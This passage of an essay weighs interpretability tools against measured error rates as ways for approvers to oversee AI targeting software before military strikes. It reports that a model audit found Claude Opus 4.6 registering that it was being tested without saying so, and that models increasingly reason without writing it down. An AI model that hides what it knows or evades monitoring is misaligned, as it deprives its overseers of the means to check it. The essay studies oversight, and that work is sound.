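Stated reasons might matter less if specialists could examine the system's computation directly. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata*, the Italian edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that it is an illusion to think people can intervene in an AI war while nobody fully understands how the systems work. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system computes and what its overseer can understand before a strike. To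 narrow it, he calls for methods from the study of human intentions and for more interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs.

The best argument for this approach is that systems like A and B in the earlier example print the same rationale, so an approver cannot tell them apart by reading it. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The company found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

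One new way to read internal activity is to translate it into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that works as follows:

1. A language model processes some text, and the researchers copy a list of numbers from inside it. This list, called an activation, represents part of the model's state at that moment.
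2. A second model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a description in ordinary language.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts the second and third models to make the recovered numbers closer to the originals.

The training objective is to reduce the difference between *h* and R(V(*h*)), where *h* is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. A description scores well if it preserves enough information to rebuild the activation.

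In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods, including changing the prompt. In another test, automated investigators with the tool were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those without it.

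But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. An activation can also contain information that the model didn't use to decide. Systems A and B both read the old database label, so a description of either one's internal state might mention it. Someone would still have to alter the label, in the file or inside the model, to find out that it decides the nomination only in A.

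Other doubts are more general. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp, and that the model may contain no process simple enough for people to follow. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, objects that researchers who distrust a model's outward behavior often assume too readily that its internals will be more trustworthy. He used to find the argument for trusting internals over behavior persuasive but no longer does.

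The main reply is that a tool can be useful without explaining everything. Anthropic's team has moved away from the goal of fully understanding neural networks and toward safety work that could produce results in 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey also says these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

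A calculation with invented error rates shows how a tool could be useful and still fall short of that standard. Take the 1,000 nominations from the previous section, 50 of which depended on an old record. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It would raise 135 flags, 40 of them correct. At half an hour per file, staff could check the flagged files in about 68 hours, instead of 500 for the whole batch. But 10 of the nominations that depended on an old record would pass without a flag. The monitor would help staff decide what to check first, but the absence of a flag would not be enough reason to approve a strike.

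### Who would run the internal checks

An approver could not do this work. It takes access to the model's internal activity and specialists who know how to test what they find there. For a commercial model, that access usually comes through the company that made it. The Pentagon would need contracts that gave its own testers or an independent evaluator this access on a network cleared for target files.

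The checks could happen at three stages. Before deployment, specialists could run the model on prepared files with known answers and check whether it relies on old labels or on a commander's known opinion. During operations, an automated monitor could examine each recommendation and send the approver a flag. After a bad strike, investigators could reconstruct what had influenced the model. Lindsey reports a growing need for such forensic work on Anthropic's own systems. The military would have to keep the input file and the exact version of the model, and preferably the recorded activity, because another version might compute the answer differently.

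Replacing the model would mean training a new verbalizer and reconstructor, because both begin as copies of the model they are meant to describe. A monitor built for Claude could not be assumed to work on the models that replaced it in Maven.

Testers would also have to examine the component that produces the recommendation. If a simple database rule in another program does that and the language model only writes the rationale, an impressive translation of the model's internal state could distract people from the rule.

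### Showing measured performance

Another answer to Maoz is that oversight shouldn't depend on a machine's reasons. The captain of a destroyer has to know how accurate a cruise missile is, when it tends to fail and which rules govern its use, but doesn't have to understand how it steers itself. The captain is still responsible for the decision to fire. On this view, an approver needs the same kind of knowledge about decision-support software and should treat its stated reasons as hypotheses. Testers can count the software's errors, but phrases like "the system intended" may not correspond to anything inside it.

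Testers would measure each component separately. One component might estimate civilian harm, while another checks whether the reference data are older than the latest confirmed information about the site. Each would have to outperform the existing human process on the same task, under realistic conditions and against deliberate attempts to make it fail. The military would publish the error rates. A date checker would plausibly have caught the old record before the Minab strike, although commanders reportedly bypassed more general warnings about the age of the data.

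Wood supports much of this reasoning. He notes that many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar, contain little or no AI, and that a soldier who can predict their behavior can use them responsibly without an explanation. For more complex systems, he compares the operator to the handler of a combat dog. The handler has learned from long experience when the dog will behave and when it may not, even without being able to read its mind. The handler can probably predict that dog's behavior better than an animal psychologist who has a better theory of dogs in general.

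The proposal's greatest strength is that it measures correctness, which neither a faithful explanation nor a convincing one guarantees. It also applies the same measurement to the human process, and the approver should know if analysts working without the software would have made twice as many mistakes.

The missile comparison is weaker than it first appears, though, because targeting software helps identify what is at a set of coordinates, while a cruise missile only has to reach them. A missile can do that perfectly and still destroy a school if someone misidentified the target. A commander can judge a target without understanding the missile's guidance system, but may have no way to judge it without knowing the basis for the software's recommendation.

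Average performance also says little about a particular building. Suppose testers know the truth about those 1,000 nominations, and 50 of them were wrong. (The error counts are invented.)

| Kind of nomination | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No old record | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Old record, but recent evidence would suffice | 250 | 9 | 4% |
| Depends on the old record | 50 | 20 | 40% |
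| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

An approver considering the supposed command post would see a 5% error rate, though the relevant rate is 40%. Sorting by the age of the record raises the figure only to about 10%, since 29 of the 300 nominations with an old record were wrong. To find the 40% group, the military has to know which input decided each nomination, and that requires a faithful explanation or a set of reruns. The most important performance figure therefore depends on the kind of information this proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

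The overall error rate can change even if the software doesn't. At the start of a war, staff may nominate many old sites that nobody has had time to recheck. If the share of nominations that depend on old records rises from 5% to 30%, and the error rates within the groups stay the same, the overall error rate rises from 5% to about 14%. The screen would still show 5% until someone ran new tests. The problem is worse in conditions that never appeared in the tests, since there is no reason to expect the old rates to hold. Wood makes the related point that training cannot include every object from every angle and in every kind of weather.

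Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. A perfect score on 300 files is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 1%. At 340 nominations a day, that would mean about three errors daily. The trials also have to resemble the real files, and testers have to know the correct answers.

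Testers could answer some of these objections by reporting results for each kind of target, warning when a file differs from anything they have tested, and withholding a number when they have no good basis for one. An approver might still trust even a sound figure too much. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, although its advice was no better.

Wood's solution, an experienced handler, is attractive for unfamiliar cases, but a target approver would struggle to gain that experience. A dog's handler sees the dog's mistakes and works with the same animal for years. An approver may never learn who was in the building, and the software may change before the approver becomes familiar with how it behaves. Regularly reviewing past strikes and sending the results to the people who approved them would make the comparison with a dog handler more convincing.

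### The command post on the approver's screen

Suppose again that the command post has become an ambulance station, and the software nominates it because of the eight-year-old label. The approver might see any of the following, depending on what the military required. The figures for the flag and the test results come from the invented examples above.

| Requirement | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
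| An explanation, with no test of faithfulness | "Heavy radio traffic and vehicle movements at all hours indicate a command post." |
| An explanation that must name the decisive input | "The target database lists this building as a command post. Without that entry, the system would not nominate it." |
| A check of internal activity | "Warning: this nomination may depend on an old database entry. About 30% of these warnings are right." |
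| Overall test results | "In tests, 95% of the system's nominations were correct." |
| Test results for similar nominations | "In tests, 40% of nominations that depended on an old entry were wrong." |

The opening line is the most persuasive but helps the approver least. It would still satisfy the Declaration's wording on transparency, which does not cover individual outputs. The overall test result is accurate, but it could easily reassure an approver even when the system has recommended the wrong building.

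The warning assumes that a neural network did the scoring. With the simple points system in the example, examining the internal activity would only mean reading the sum, and the screen could show the label's 55 points directly. Engineers should probably do that wherever a simple system performs well enough. The Lieber Institute essay points out that an opaque model may not be more accurate, although some researchers believe that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain.

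The most useful display would combine two of these lines and add the date: "The system nominated this building because of an eight-year-old database entry. In tests, 40% of nominations that depended on such entries were wrong." An officer could read that in a few seconds, which addresses much of Wood's concern about time pressure, and would not have to judge whether the prose sounded right. The display also fits the suggestion in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation should help someone make a decision.

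Engineers would have to do most of the work behind those two sentences, rerunning the file without the label, working out which group it belonged to and keeping the error rates up to date. Wood is right that much of explainability's value lies in such work, but the approver needs the result before the strike, while there is still time to order a new image of the building.
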